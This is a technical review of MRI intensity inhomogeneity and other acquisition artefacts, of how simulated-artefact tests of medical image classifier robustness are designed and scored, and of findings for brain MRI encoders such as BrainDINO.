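# Robustness of medical image classifiers to scanner intensity inhomogeneity and acquisition artefacts, and how it has been measured

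## How scanners alter image brightness, and what robustness means

A medical image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a scan and returns a label such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy". Its developers train it on scans with a known diagnosis, often from a handful of hospitals, and want it to work on scans from other hospitals. A scan's brightness depends on the patient's tissue, but also on the scanner's coils and settings and the patient's position and movement. An acquisition artefact is any feature of the image that comes from the scanner, the protocol or patient motion rather than anatomy. A classifier is robust to an artefact if its correct answers stay correct when the artefact is present. Much of the research on this concerns magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, where a persistent problem is the bias field, a smooth drift in brightness across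 the image.

### From radio signal to picture

An MRI scanner holds the patient in a strong magnetic field, usually of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T) in hospitals. A transmit coil sends a short radio pulse that tips the magnetisation of the hydrogen nuclei in the body by some angle, the flip angle. The tipped magnetisation rotates and induces a voltage in receive coils placed near the body. Additional magnetic gradients make the speed of rotation depend on position, and because of this each sample of the voltage measures one spatial frequency: how much of a stripe pattern with a given spacing and direction the body part contains. The grid of all these samples is k-space. Its centre holds the broad variations in brightness and its outer parts hold edges and fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform adds the stripe patterns up into an image:

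m(x) = | Σₖ s(k) · exp(2πi k·x) |

Here s(k) is the complex number recorded at spatial frequency k, and x is a position. The sum is also complex, but its phase contains little information about anatomy, so for most purposes the scanner keeps only the magnitude, shown by the vertical bars.

MRI brightness has no fixed unit, because a value depends on pulse timing, coil sensitivity, amplifier gain and the scaling in the manufacturer's software. Computed tomography (CT) uses the Hounsfield scale, which sets water at 0 and air at −1000, so a given value means roughly the same thing on any calibrated machine. Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets*, compared the median brightness of scans across public collections. The medians in the OASIS collections, which cover ageing and dementia, were widely scattered and ran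 above 300, while those in several tumour and multiple sclerosis collections were close to zero, probably because the curators had already normalised the scans. Rescaling each scan by a single number can remove a difference in overall scale, but a scale that varies within the scan is harder to correct.

### The bias field

The usual description of an uneven scale is a product:

observed image = bias field × true image + noise, or v(x) = f(x)·u(x) + n(x)

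*N4ITK* (Tustison, Avants and colleagues, 2010) uses this model with independent Gaussian noise. The field f is a smooth gain, close to 1 in most places. Without the noise term, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log v = log f + log u, and most correction methods work in that form.

Receive coils are one cause. Tissue close to a coil gives a stronger signal than tissue far from it, as *Quality control in functional MRI studies with MRIQC and fMRIPrep* notes in its catalogue of artefacts, and Hou (2006), in *A Review on MR Image Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction*, singles out surface coils, which lie directly against the body, as the worst case. The transmit coil adds its own unevenness. For a simple sequence with a small flip angle, Webb, Shchelokova and colleagues (2022), in *Novel materials in magnetic resonance imaging*, give the signal as

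signal ∝ sin(γ B₁⁺ τ) · B₁⁻

where B₁⁺ is the transmit field, τ the length of the pulse, γ a constant of the hydrogen nucleus, and B₁⁻ the receive field (strictly, its complex conjugate). The product inside the sine is the flip angle. Where the transmit field is weak, the pulse tips the magnetisation too little and the signal changes.

Stronger magnets make this worse. The radio frequency rises in proportion to the field, from 64 MHz at 1.5 T to 128 MHz at 3 T, and the wavelength inside the body is roughly c/(ν√ε), where c is the speed of light, ν the frequency and ε the relative permittivity of tissue. If ε is about 60, a plausible figure for brain, the wavelength is about 60 cm at 1.5 T, 30 cm at 3 T and 13 cm at 7 T. Once the wavelength is comparable to the size of the body part, the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. *Multiparametric imaging with heterogeneous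 radiofrequency fields* reports simulations in which the transmit field varies across the torso by 7% (standard deviation divided by mean) at 1.5 T and has deep troughs at 3 T. Webb and colleagues show that the transmit field in the head at 7 T is strong in the centre and weak around the temporal lobes. The review *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain* describes the bias field at 0.5 T as almost invisible.

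The patient's body also affects image brightness. Larger heads and bodies need a higher transmit voltage, and Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2021), in *Transmit Field Bias Correction of T1w/T2w Myelin Maps*, warn that head size, weight and body mass index therefore correlate with residual brightness errors. *DSC Perfusion MRI Artefact Reduction Strategies* lists coil placement and metal implants as other factors, and *Harmonization Strategies in Multicenter MRI-Based Radiomics* reports that the degree of bias varies between patients even on one vendor's machines and under one protocol. The bias field can therefore carry information about the patient's size, and through size about sex or age, which a classifier could in principle exploit.

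The multiplicative model is an approximation, because an uneven flip angle can alter the contrast between tissues as well as their brightness. Webb and colleagues recall that the varying contrast of 7 T head scans put neuroradiologists off. At 3 T, Glasser and colleagues consider the effect on contrast insubstantial over the usual range of flip angles, so a smooth gain is a fair description for the scanners used in most classifier studies.

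A 20% drop in gain across the head can make white matter on one side look darker than grey matter on the other. Suppose that white matter has a true brightness of 120 and grey matter 100, and that the gain falls from 1.0 on one side to 0.8 on the other. White matter on the dim side then has a measured brightness of 96, below the 100 of grey matter on the bright side. A rule that labels everything above 110 as white matter is right on the bright side but misses all the white matter on the dim side. The ratio between neighbouring tissues doesn't change, however, because grey matter on the dim side falls to 80, and 96 to 80 is still 1.2 to 1. That may be why trained readers cope with inhomogeneity of 10–30%, the range given in *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*, while methods that rely on absolute brightness do not.

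If white matter has a true brightness of 120 and grey matter 100, grey matter can appear brighter than white matter when the lowest gain is less than 100/120, or 0.83, of the highest. In the convention that Tustison and colleagues follow, a "20%" field has gains from 0.9 to 1.1 and a "40%" field from 0.8 to 1.2. Even a 20% field can therefore reverse the order, with white matter at 108 and grey matter at 110.

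### Ghosts, ripples, stripes, noise and blur

Other artefacts are easiest to understand as damage to k-space. The scanner fills k-space over several minutes, so if the head moves partway through, the early and late samples record it in different positions. The Fourier transform turns this mismatch into faint, displaced copies of the head, known as ghosting. Researchers have put more effort into correcting this artefact than any other. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* (Yu, Mdletshe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 deep-learning studies, 11 of which dealt with rigid motion such as a turning head.

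Gibbs ringing appears as fine ripples alongside sharp edges, because a sharp edge contains all spatial frequencies and the scanner records them only up to a limit. A k-space spike is a single corrupted sample, caused for instance by an electrical discharge. Each sample corresponds to one stripe pattern, so the spike produces stripes across the entire image. Blur occurs when the outer part of k-space is lost because the signal decays during a long readout, or when thick slices average neighbouring tissue.

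Rician noise arises in the last step, when the scanner takes the magnitude of the complex image. Electronic and thermal noise adds Gaussian errors to the real and imaginary parts, and taking the magnitude makes every value positive. The resulting noise is still approximately Gaussian in bright tissue. In air, where the true signal is zero, the average value is about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, so the Gaussian term in the model above is wrong where the signal is weak.

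Other kinds of scanner have their own versions of these faults, though the physics differs and the match is sometimes loose.

| MRI artefact | CT | X-ray | Slide scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias field | Darkening towards the centre, because tissue filters out the softer X-rays | Beam weaker towards one side of the tube | Uneven lamp light |
| Motion ghosting | Streaks and doubled edges | Motion blur | Misaligned image tiles |
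| Gibbs ringing | Overshoot at edges from sharp reconstruction filters | Halos from edge enhancement | Halos from sharpening |
| k-space spike | Rings from a faulty detector element | Dead lines or pixels | Stripes from a dirty or faulty sensor |
| Rician noise | Photon noise, with streaks at low dose | Photon noise | Camera noise |
| Blur | Thick slices, large X-ray source | Large X-ray source | Poor focus |

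Uneven illumination in optical images closely resembles intensity inhomogeneity in MRI. Hou points out that the same multiplicative model describes both, and that correction methods have been shared between MRI and microscopy.

### What N4 does, and what it cannot do

Most brain MRI studies try to remove the bias field before classifying the image, and the standard tool is N4, an algorithm by Tustison and colleagues. *DeepN4* (Kanakaraj, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists seven common neuroimaging packages that include N4.

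N4 exploits the fact that a bias field smears the histogram, the count of how many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) have each brightness. White matter that ought to pile up at one value spreads over a range. In logarithms the field adds to the true image, so the observed histogram is roughly the true one blurred by the spread of the field. The documentation of ITK, the open-source toolkit that contains N4, describes a loop between sharpening this histogram and smoothing the field estimate. In more detail, N4 sharpens the histogram, works out from it the expected true brightness of each voxel, and subtracts that from the current brightness. What remains is a ragged first guess at the field. N4 fits a smooth surface made of B-splines (polynomial pieces joined over a grid of control points) to this guess, subtracts the surface from the log image and starts again:

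ûₙ = ûₙ₋₁ − S{ ûₙ₋₁ − E[û | ûₙ₋₁] }

where û is the log of the true image, ûₙ its estimate after n rounds, E the expected value and S the smoothing. The loop ends when there is almost nothing left to subtract. The sum of all the surfaces is the log of the field. In their tests on simulated brains, Tustison and colleagues began with a grid spacing of 200 mm, about the length of a head, and halved it in steps to 50 mm, since stronger magnets produce fields with finer structure.

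N4 makes brightness within each tissue more even. On scans from ADNI, a large North American study of Alzheimer's disease, *Zero-shot Bias Correction* (2025) reports that the spread of brightness (standard deviation over mean) fell from 0.155 to 0.118 within white matter and from 0.194 to 0.163 within grey matter. The remaining variation is a mixture of noise, real differences in tissue and uncorrected field, in unknown proportions. A lower figure is not always better, because giving all white matter the same brightness would reduce the spread to zero but also erase real differences in tissue.

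For any smooth positive function g, the products f·u and (f·g)·(u/g) are the same image. The scan alone therefore cannot show whether a gradual change in brightness comes from the scanner or the brain, so every correction method has to add an assumption. N4 assumes that the field is smooth and that a sharper histogram is closer to the truth. But anatomy also varies smoothly. Hou notes that field and tissue overlap in the low spatial frequencies, which limits what filtering can achieve. Glasser and colleagues observe that grey and white matter are themselves non-uniform, in independent ways, so forcing one to be even biases the other. The assumption is weaker still outside the brain; Zhu, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *VHU-Net*, argue that it breaks down in the abdomen and prostate.

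A broad area of damaged white matter raises or lowers brightness smoothly over centimetres, much as a bias field does, and Luu and colleagues caution that overcorrection may reduce the contrast of lesions. Undercorrection leaves brightness gradients in the image. *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer's Detection in MRI* justifies its use of N4 on the ground that a model might exploit these gradients instead of learning anatomy. This rationale is sensible, but experiments are needed to show whether correction protects a classifier.

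### Three meanings of robustness

A typical classifier computes a score for each scan and labels the scan diseased if the score passes a threshold. Accuracy is the share of test images that get the right label. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An artefact can change accuracy without changing the AUC. Suppose every diseased case scores 0.70, every healthy case scores 0.40, and the threshold is 0.50. If a bias field lowers all scores by 0.25, the AUC is still 1, but the classifier now labels every scan healthy.

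Write h for the classifier, xᵢ for a test image with correct label yᵢ, and T_θ(xᵢ) for that image after an artefact with settings θ, which for a bias field would fix the shape and depth of the gain. Average accuracy under sampled artefacts is the mean over test images of

Pr_θ [ h(T_θ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

with θ drawn at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses. In practice the experimenter makes some altered copies of each image and counts the correct answers.

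Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images for which h(T_θ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every θ in a stated range. The altered versions of an image over that range form its perturbation set, and if the classifier gets any of them wrong, the image counts as an error. Testing a finite number of samples cannot establish that an image is classified correctly over a continuous range. A search for failures gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, called the certified accuracy.

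Accuracy on a held-out scanner is the share of images a classifier labels correctly when it is tested on real, not simulated, images from a scanner, vendor or site that supplied no training data.

None of the three determines the others. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy when the samples come from the same perturbation set, but the gap can be almost any size. In a test set of 100 images, if each image is misclassified under 1% of the sampled fields, average accuracy is 99% and worst-case accuracy is zero. If instead one image is misclassified under every field and the other 99 never are, both are 99%.

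Accuracy at a held-out hospital is an even looser measure of robustness to bias fields. A classifier's predictions might stay the same under every field with gains between 0.9 and 1.1, yet it could still perform poorly at a new hospital where different pulse timing has changed the contrast between grey and white matter, which no bias field in the set reproduces. Another classifier might perform well there only because that hospital's fields are mild, even though a stronger field would change most of its predictions. A new hospital also brings new patients, who may be older or at an earlier stage of disease, so a fall in accuracy may not come from the scanner.

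## How simulated-artefact tests are built

Experimenters often measure robustness to scanner artefacts by simulating an artefact at several strengths on test scans with known labels. They then compare the classifier's score on the altered scans with its score on the originals. Both versions of a scan show the same anatomy and have the same correct label, so any change in the classifier's answer comes from the artefact. Each step involves choices, so two experiments that both report robustness to bias fields may have measured quite different things.

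### The clean scans

In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026) tested five encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (features) that can be used to train a small classifier. They started with four kinds of MRI scan from each of 95 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They then applied seven artefacts, each at five settings, to these 380 volumes, producing 13,300 altered ones.

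The "clean" originals in such a test have no simulated artefacts, but they can already contain real ones. The glioma scans, for example, came from six Nigerian centres with 1.5 T scanners and have more noise and artefacts than comparable Western collections. A simulated bias field multiplies the scanner's own bias field, which is already in the image. If the two slope in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the altered scan can be more uniform in intensity than the original.

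The clean score must also not be inflated by overlap between training and test data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, tested an encoder called BrainDINO on Alzheimer's staging with 2,182 scans from 382 people. A person's diagnosis hardly changes between visits, so a classifier trained on one visit can get the next one right by recognising the person. They therefore kept all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set.

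### Three ways to make a bias field

Mielcarz and colleagues used a paraboloid, which is brightest in the middle and darkens towards the edges:

B(x, y, z) = 1 − λ · [ (x − x₀)²/H² + (y − y₀)²/W² + (z − z₀)²/D² ]

Here H, W and D are the sides of the volume in voxels, (x₀, y₀, z₀) is its centre and λ is the severity. At a corner, each of the three fractions is ¼, so the gain is 1 − 0.75λ. The mildest setting, λ = 0.6, gives a corner gain of 0.55. The strongest, λ = 1.4, gives −0.05, which is physically meaningless. The program clips brightness values to the range from 0 to 1, so voxels with negative gain become black.

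The corners of a head scan mostly contain air, so the brain gets a much gentler field than the corner figures suggest. An ellipsoidal brain that just touches the six sides of the volume has a gain of 1 − 0.25λ all over its surface, which is 0.85 at the mildest setting and 0.65 at the strongest. The field's shape never varies, so this simulator cannot reproduce the lopsided pattern of a surface coil.

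Low-order polynomials allow more shapes. TorchIO, an open-source Python library for medical images, computes the gain as

f(x, y, z) = exp( Σ cᵢⱼₖ · xⁱ yʲ zᵏ ), summed over i + j + k ≤ 3

with coordinates that run from about −1 to 1 across the volume. The exponential keeps the gain positive. There are 20 coefficients, and the documentation of TorchIO's *RandomBiasField* traces the model to a 1999 paper by Van Leemput and colleagues on classifying brain tissue. By default the program draws each coefficient at random between −0.5 and 0.5. At the middle of a side, the gain then typically differs from the gain at the centre by a factor of about 1.6 (one standard deviation), and at a corner by a factor of about 3.5. Because so few numbers fix the whole field, polynomials are also convenient for mathematical proofs of robustness.

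MONAI, another open-source library, has a similar simulator built on Legendre polynomials, which all equal 1 at the upper end of their range. In version 1.0.1 the default coefficients lie between 0 and 0.1. Because none of them can be negative, the field is always brightest at the same corner of the volume, and anyone who keeps the defaults tests gradients in roughly one direction only. If every coefficient has its average value of 0.05, the gain is about 0.98 at the centre, 2.7 at that corner and 0.74 at the opposite one.

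Smooth random fields have no fixed formula for their shape. Simkó, Ruiter and colleagues (2023), in *Improving MR image quality with a multi-task model, using convolutional losses*, used them to train a network that removes artefacts. They drew random values on a 32 × 32 grid in such a way that the correlation between two points depends on the distance r between them:

cov(r) = exp( −(π/4) · (r/l)² )

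The length scale l, varied from 10 to 50 grid cells, determines how fast the field can change across the image. With l = 10, points a third of the image apart have a correlation of about 0.41, so the field can have several bright and dark patches. With l = 50, even opposite edges have a correlation of about 0.7, and the field is close to a gentle slope. *simulateBiasField*, a function in the R package ANTsR, instead creates a random field by scattering ten random points over the image and fitting a smooth B-spline surface to them.

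### Damage to k-space, and noise

Ghosting, Gibbs ringing and spikes are easiest to simulate in k-space, the image's grid of spatial frequencies. Mielcarz and colleagues compute this grid by taking the Fourier transform of the finished image, then alter some of its entries, transform back and keep the magnitude. The computed grid differs from the scanner's own data because the finished image no longer contains the phase.

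For ghosting they weaken every third line along one axis:

K′(k) = α · K(k) if kₓ is a multiple of 3, and K(k) otherwise

A pattern of period 3 in k-space produces copies displaced by a third of the image width. Calculating the transform shows that the original image keeps 1 − (1 − α)/3 of its brightness and that each of the two ghosts has (1 − α)/3 of it. Each ghost has 10% of the original's brightness at the mildest setting, α = 0.70, and 18% at the strongest, α = 0.45.

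Mielcarz and colleagues point out that this is not a full simulation of a moving patient. Simkó and colleagues came closer. They divided 30% to 80% of the k-space lines into 4 to 24 segments, rotated and shifted the image by a different random amount for each segment, and took that segment's lines from the moved image. The result mixes several head positions in one scan, as real motion does.

Gibbs ringing follows from cutting off the outer part of k-space. With k_y counted from the centre,

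K′(k) = K(k) if |k_y| ≤ (c − 1)/2, and 0 otherwise

The width c falls over the five settings, from 169 at the mildest to 107 at the strongest. On an axis of 240 voxels, these widths would keep 70% and 45% of the frequencies. Cutting the rest removes fine detail and adds ripples (ringing), so this kind of test cannot separate the effect of ringing from that of lost resolution.

For spikes, Mielcarz and colleagues add a large number at two random frequencies:

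K′(k) = K(k) + α · max|K| at the two chosen frequencies

In an image without negative values, the largest entry of K is at the centre of k-space and equals the sum of all voxel values. Each spike therefore adds a wave with an amplitude of α times the mean brightness of the whole volume, including the air. If the brain fills a fifth of the volume and has an average brightness of 0.5, the mean is 0.1. The strongest setting, α = 1.05, then gives each wave an amplitude of about a fifth of the brain's average brightness. A tightly cropped scan contains less air, so the same α would produce stronger stripes.

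The formula for Rician noise copies the scanner's magnitude step:

I′ = √( (I + σε₁)² + (σε₂)² )

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the highest setting, σ = 0.15, empty air acquires an average brightness of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining two artefacts are Gaussian blur and a gamma transformation, I′ = I^γ, which changes contrast without imitating any particular setting of a scanner.

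### Severity scales do not match

Wu and colleagues varied the strength of their bias field from 0 to 0.4, the same range that *A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis* (Tak, Garomsa and colleagues, 2024) had used for an encoder called BrainIAC. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, 2026), a study of brain tumour outlining, used peak swings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The paraboloid has settings from 0.6 to 1.4. These numbers are on different scales, and the comparison changes when they are converted to a common measure, such as the highest gain divided by the lowest.

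| Source | Severity setting | Range of gains | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of N4 by Tustison and colleagues | 20% to 40% | 0.9–1.1 to 0.8–1.2 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Mielcarz and colleagues, whole volume | λ = 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.55–1 to 0–1 | 1.8 to unlimited |
| Mielcarz and colleagues, ellipsoidal brain | λ = 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.85–1 to 0.65–1 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Shet and colleagues, if the swing is to each side of 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.7–1.3 to 0.2–1.8 | 1.9 to 9 |
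| Simkó and colleagues | 10% to 100% | 0.95–1.05 to 0.5–2 | 1.1 to 4 |

BrainDINO's scale has no row in the table because Wu and colleagues describe the field as smooth and multiplicative but give no formula for it. Without the formula, the effect of a strength of 0.4 is unclear. The corner gain would be 0.70 if 0.4 were λ in the paraboloid, but the brightness at one corner would be multiplied by about 3,000 if 0.4 were the value of all 20 coefficients in MONAI's simulator.

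Noise levels are also hard to compare because studies define them on different scales. Mielcarz and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the full brightness range, from 0.07 to 0.15, while Shet and colleagues use 0.05 to 0.20 of the standard deviation of brightness within the brain. If that standard deviation were 0.15 of the full range, Shet and colleagues' strongest noise would be 0.03 of the full range, less than half the weakest level used by Mielcarz and colleagues. Simkó and colleagues specify noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in k-space, from −12 to 10 decibels.

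The order of the levels may not match their severity. In the encoder study, smaller values of α and c mean stronger ghosting and ringing. The five gamma settings are 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.75 and 2.00, so the third is the mildest because it is closest to 1.

Experimenters often set severity levels by eye. Mielcarz and colleagues looked at examples and chose settings that ranged from subtle to pronounced but kept the anatomy recognisable. They warn that these levels are not calibrated clinical grades. Shet and colleagues set their maximum severities after inspecting previews. The brain-tumour classifier study *SERA-Net* (2026) used fifteen perturbations that had to be visible without making the image unrecognisable. Simkó and colleagues cite a real range of 10% to 40% for bias fields but went up to 100% so that the fields would cause about the same mean squared error as their other artefacts.

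*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets severity by a target for image similarity rather than by eye. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of medical imaging and uses SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. Level 1 is an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 between the original and the altered image, level 2 is 0.80 to 0.89, and so on down to 0.50 to 0.59 for level 5. A binary search finds the setting for each perturbation by trying a value, measuring the SSIM, and halving the range of possible values until the SSIM falls in the target band. Some perturbations never reach level 5, so the search stops after a fixed number of attempts.

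This gives all artefacts a common scale, but equal SSIM doesn't mean equal realism. Apart from two small constants, the SSIM of a window with itself multiplied by a gain g is

SSIM = ( 2g / (1 + g²) )²

A gain of 0.9 gives an SSIM of 0.99, and a gain of 0.8 gives 0.95. A "20%" field like those Tustison and colleagues used to test N4 is therefore too mild for level 1, and a "40%" field reaches level 1 at most. An SSIM of 0.55, in the middle of level 5, would require a gain of about 0.44 across the image. A benchmark that averages over all five levels would thus give most of its weight to bias fields stronger than scanners usually produce.

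### Where the artefact enters

Between the scanner and the classifier there are usually several preparatory steps. Tak and colleagues, for example, correct the bias field with N4, resample the scan to 1 mm voxels, align it with a standard brain and remove the skull. Most pipelines also normalise brightness, often by subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation s:

z = (v − μ) / s

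Z-score normalisation replaces each voxel value v with z = (v − μ)/s, where μ and s are the scan's mean and standard deviation. Multiplying the whole scan by a uniform gain c also multiplies μ and s by c, so z does not change. An artefact that only makes the scan 20% brighter therefore has no effect if it is added before normalisation, but it changes the network's input if it is added afterwards. Normalisation removes the average effect of a bias field but not its variation across the scan, because it uses the same mean and standard deviation for every voxel.

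Shet and colleagues add their artefacts before normalisation, so that the test measures the effect of real degradation and not of a rescaling that the network's pipeline would undo. Wu and colleagues alter the raw volumes, and Mielcarz and colleagues alter a common version of each scan before preparing it separately for each encoder.

Whether the simulated field is added before or after N4 matters even more. If it is added before, N4 may remove most of it, so a stable score shows that the pipeline as a whole copes with such fields, but the network itself might still be fragile. A field added after N4 tests the network alone, under conditions that would arise in practice only if the correction failed or was left out. The choice of simulator can also make the pipeline look more robust than it is. N4 represents the field as a B-spline surface, so simulated fields built from B-splines should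 be among the easiest for it to remove.

Preparation can also make an artefact worse. BrainIAC's pipeline in the encoder study normalises each scan using the mean and standard deviation of its non-zero voxels, which after skull removal are the brain voxels. Rician noise, ghosting and ringing put small positive values into the black background, so the calculation then includes the whole volume. Suppose the brain fills a fifth of the volume, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the artefact raises the background from 0 to 0.01. The normalised value of a voxel with brightness 0.6 rises from 0.7 to 2.4, although the brain has not changed. Shet and colleagues avoid this by applying artefacts only inside the brain mask.

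### Scores, and what they hide

The simplest summary is the drop from the clean score. Cui and colleagues average it over a set P of perturbations at one severity level:

mean drop = (1/|P|) · Σ ( M_clean − M_perturbed ), summed over P

where M is whatever score suits the task. The average can conceal a single disastrous artefact among many harmless ones. It also favours models that were weak to begin with, since a classifier with a clean AUC of 0.55 cannot lose more than 0.05 before it reaches chance.

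A drop in score is hard to interpret without the clean score. Wu and colleagues used the macro-AUC, the average AUC over the three disease stages, and the clean scores were only 0.59 to 0.69. Under the strongest contrast change, BrainDINO fell from 0.69 to 0.63 and BrainIAC from 0.59 to 0.55. BrainIAC had the smaller drop, but it lost 44% of its margin over chance (0.5), compared with 32% for BrainDINO.

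Mean corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of damaged photographs by Hendrycks and Dietterich. It divides a model's errors by those of a reference network, so that hard and easy artefacts count about equally. If E(s, a) is the model's error rate under artefact a at severity s, and E_ref is the same for the reference, then

CE(a) = Σₛ E(s, a) / Σₛ E_ref(s, a)

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(a) over all artefacts. ImageNet-C used 15 artefacts, five severities and an early image classifier, AlexNet, as the reference.

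A low CE can reflect good accuracy on clean images alone. If an artefact raises a model's error rate from 10% to 20% and the reference model's from 30% to 40%, CE is 0.5, although both rose by ten percentage points. A relative version subtracts each model's clean error first, which gives 1 here. Error rates can also mislead in diagnosis when few patients have the disease. If 5% of the test patients are ill and an artefact makes the classifier call everyone healthy, the error rate is only 5%.

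Mielcarz and colleagues did not measure classification at all. They compared the features of clean and altered scans with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Each row of X contains the features of one clean scan, and the same row of Y contains those of its altered version. Both matrices are centred by subtracting their average over all scans, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the patients have kept their positions relative to one another. CKA needs no labels, but the centring makes it ignore any shift that is the same for every patient. Such a shift could push all of a classifier's scores across its threshold while CKA stayed at 1. Conversely, CKA can fall because features have moved a great deal in directions that the classifier doesn't use.

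Whatever the score, the comparison between clean and altered scans should be paired. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean scans right and 75 after an artefact is added, and the five lost scans are the only ones whose result changed. If the experimenter treats the two sets as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the drop is about −7 to 17 percentage points, which includes zero. Using the change in each scan instead gives an interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. For an AUC, the usual method is the bootstrap. The experimenter draws patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's scans together, then computes the difference between the clean and altered AUCs for that draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The significance tests that Wu and colleagues describe for classification compare BrainDINO with other encoders, not clean scans with altered ones.

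Shet and colleagues drew one random version of each artefact at each severity and applied it to all 271 test cases. This keeps the comparison between patients fair, but an interval over patients, however narrow, does not include the variation between random versions. Another bias field with the same peak swing, for example, might darken a different part of the brain and do more damage, or less. Measuring that variation requires repeating the test with many fields.

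### How often the artefacts occur

The user of a simulator chooses which artefacts it produces, so the test doesn't measure which artefacts real scanners produce, or how often. Suppose accuracy is 80% on clean scans and 60% at the highest severity. The artefact lowers a hospital's overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points if 1% of its scans are that bad and the rest are clean, but by 4 points if 20% are that bad. The simulated test gives the same result in both cases. Averaging over five equally weighted severity levels assumes they are equally common, but nobody has measured how common each one is. Shet and colleagues therefore call their corruptions a proxy for a change of scanner, not a substitute for tests on unseen patient groups.

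Simulations also tend to apply one artefact at a time, and to apply it equally to sick and healthy patients. Real scans can combine motion, noise and a bias field, which together may do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Real artefacts can also depend on the patient; brightness errors, for example, vary with head size and body weight. If patients with a disease move more than healthy volunteers, a classifier may have learned to treat the ghosting caused by motion as a sign of the disease. Adding ghosting to every scan would show that the classifier reacts to it, but the size of the error in a clinic would depend on which patients move.

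## What simulated-artefact tests have found

Simulated bias fields have greatly worsened the performance of some networks and barely affected others. In a test of Alzheimer's staging, the strongest field made no measurable difference. In a test of tumour genetics, a classifier with 99% accuracy gave every patient the same label after a small increase in field strength. Some of this variation comes from the networks, and some comes from how the scans were split between training and testing, how the images were prepared and which score was used.

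### Alzheimer's staging

In *BrainDINO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified ADNI scans as cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They froze the weights of their encoder, also called BrainDINO, and trained only the classifier. The encoder had learned from 6.6 million unlabelled MRI slices, none from ADNI. It processes 128 slices of each scan separately, and the classifier receives the average of their features. They added one artefact at a time (bias fields, Gibbs ringing or gamma contrast changes) to the raw test scans at increasing strength, and added none to the training scans.

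The same team also published this test as *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, with a data split that keeps all of a person's scans in the same subset. The two versions report very different macro-AUCs for the same encoder.

| Artefact, at the strongest setting | Split by person | Version in *BrainDINO* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Bias field (0.4) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
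| Gibbs ringing (0.4) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Gamma contrast (2.0) | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The gap probably arose because the classifier in the *BrainDINO* version could recognise patients from their other scans in the training set. That version lists 1,636 training and 546 test "subjects", and the total of 2,182 matches the number of scans that the other version attributes to 382 people. The original split was therefore probably by scan. With nearly six scans per person, a random split by scan would leave almost every test patient with at least one scan in the training set. A nearest-neighbour test in *BrainDINO* fits this explanation. The encoder's lead over its rivals was statistically significant when the test used only the one to five most similar training scans, many of which could have been other scans of the same person.

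If so, the fall from 0.95 to 0.83 under a bias field mostly reflects how the field disrupts recognition of individuals. Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses to the encoder's reliance on fine anatomical and brightness cues, but those cues would also help identify a person. Splitting the data by person gives a better test of diagnosis, and neither the bias field nor ringing, which removes fine detail, did visible harm in that split. The classifier may therefore have relied on coarse anatomy, such as enlarged ventricles.

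The rise from 0.69 to 0.71 is probably chance. If about a quarter of the 382 people were in the test set, the 95% interval around a single AUC would be roughly ±0.1. A paired comparison would be more precise, but changes of 0.01 or 0.02 are still too small to interpret. The loss under gamma 2.0 is more likely to be real, particularly as BrainIAC's score also fell. The units of the bias field are undefined, so these results cannot show how strong a field the classifier tolerates.

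The same caution about the split applies to the figures for the other two encoders, which come from the *BrainDINO* version. BM-MAE, which learned by filling in masked parts of brain scans, scored 0.76 on clean scans, 0.77 with ringing and 0.64 at gamma 2.0. BrainMVP scored 0.56, 0.56 and 0.49 under the same conditions. However, in the same paper's main comparison, BrainMVP scored 0.87 on clean scans with the full training set. A gap this large suggests that the robustness run used a different or faulty set-up, so BrainMVP's unchanged score under ringing is not evidence that it is robust.

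### Brain age and tumour outlines

Brain-age estimation, in which a model estimates a healthy person's age from a scan, gave a different pattern. On clean scans, Wu and colleagues measured mean absolute errors of 5.5 years for BrainDINO, 9.1 for BM-MAE and 16.9 for BrainMVP. Changing the contrast with a gamma of 2.0 raised the error to 7.6 years for BrainDINO and 34.6 for BM-MAE. Bias fields and ringing harmed BrainDINO more than the contrast change did, whereas in Alzheimer's staging, with the data split by person, the contrast change did more harm.

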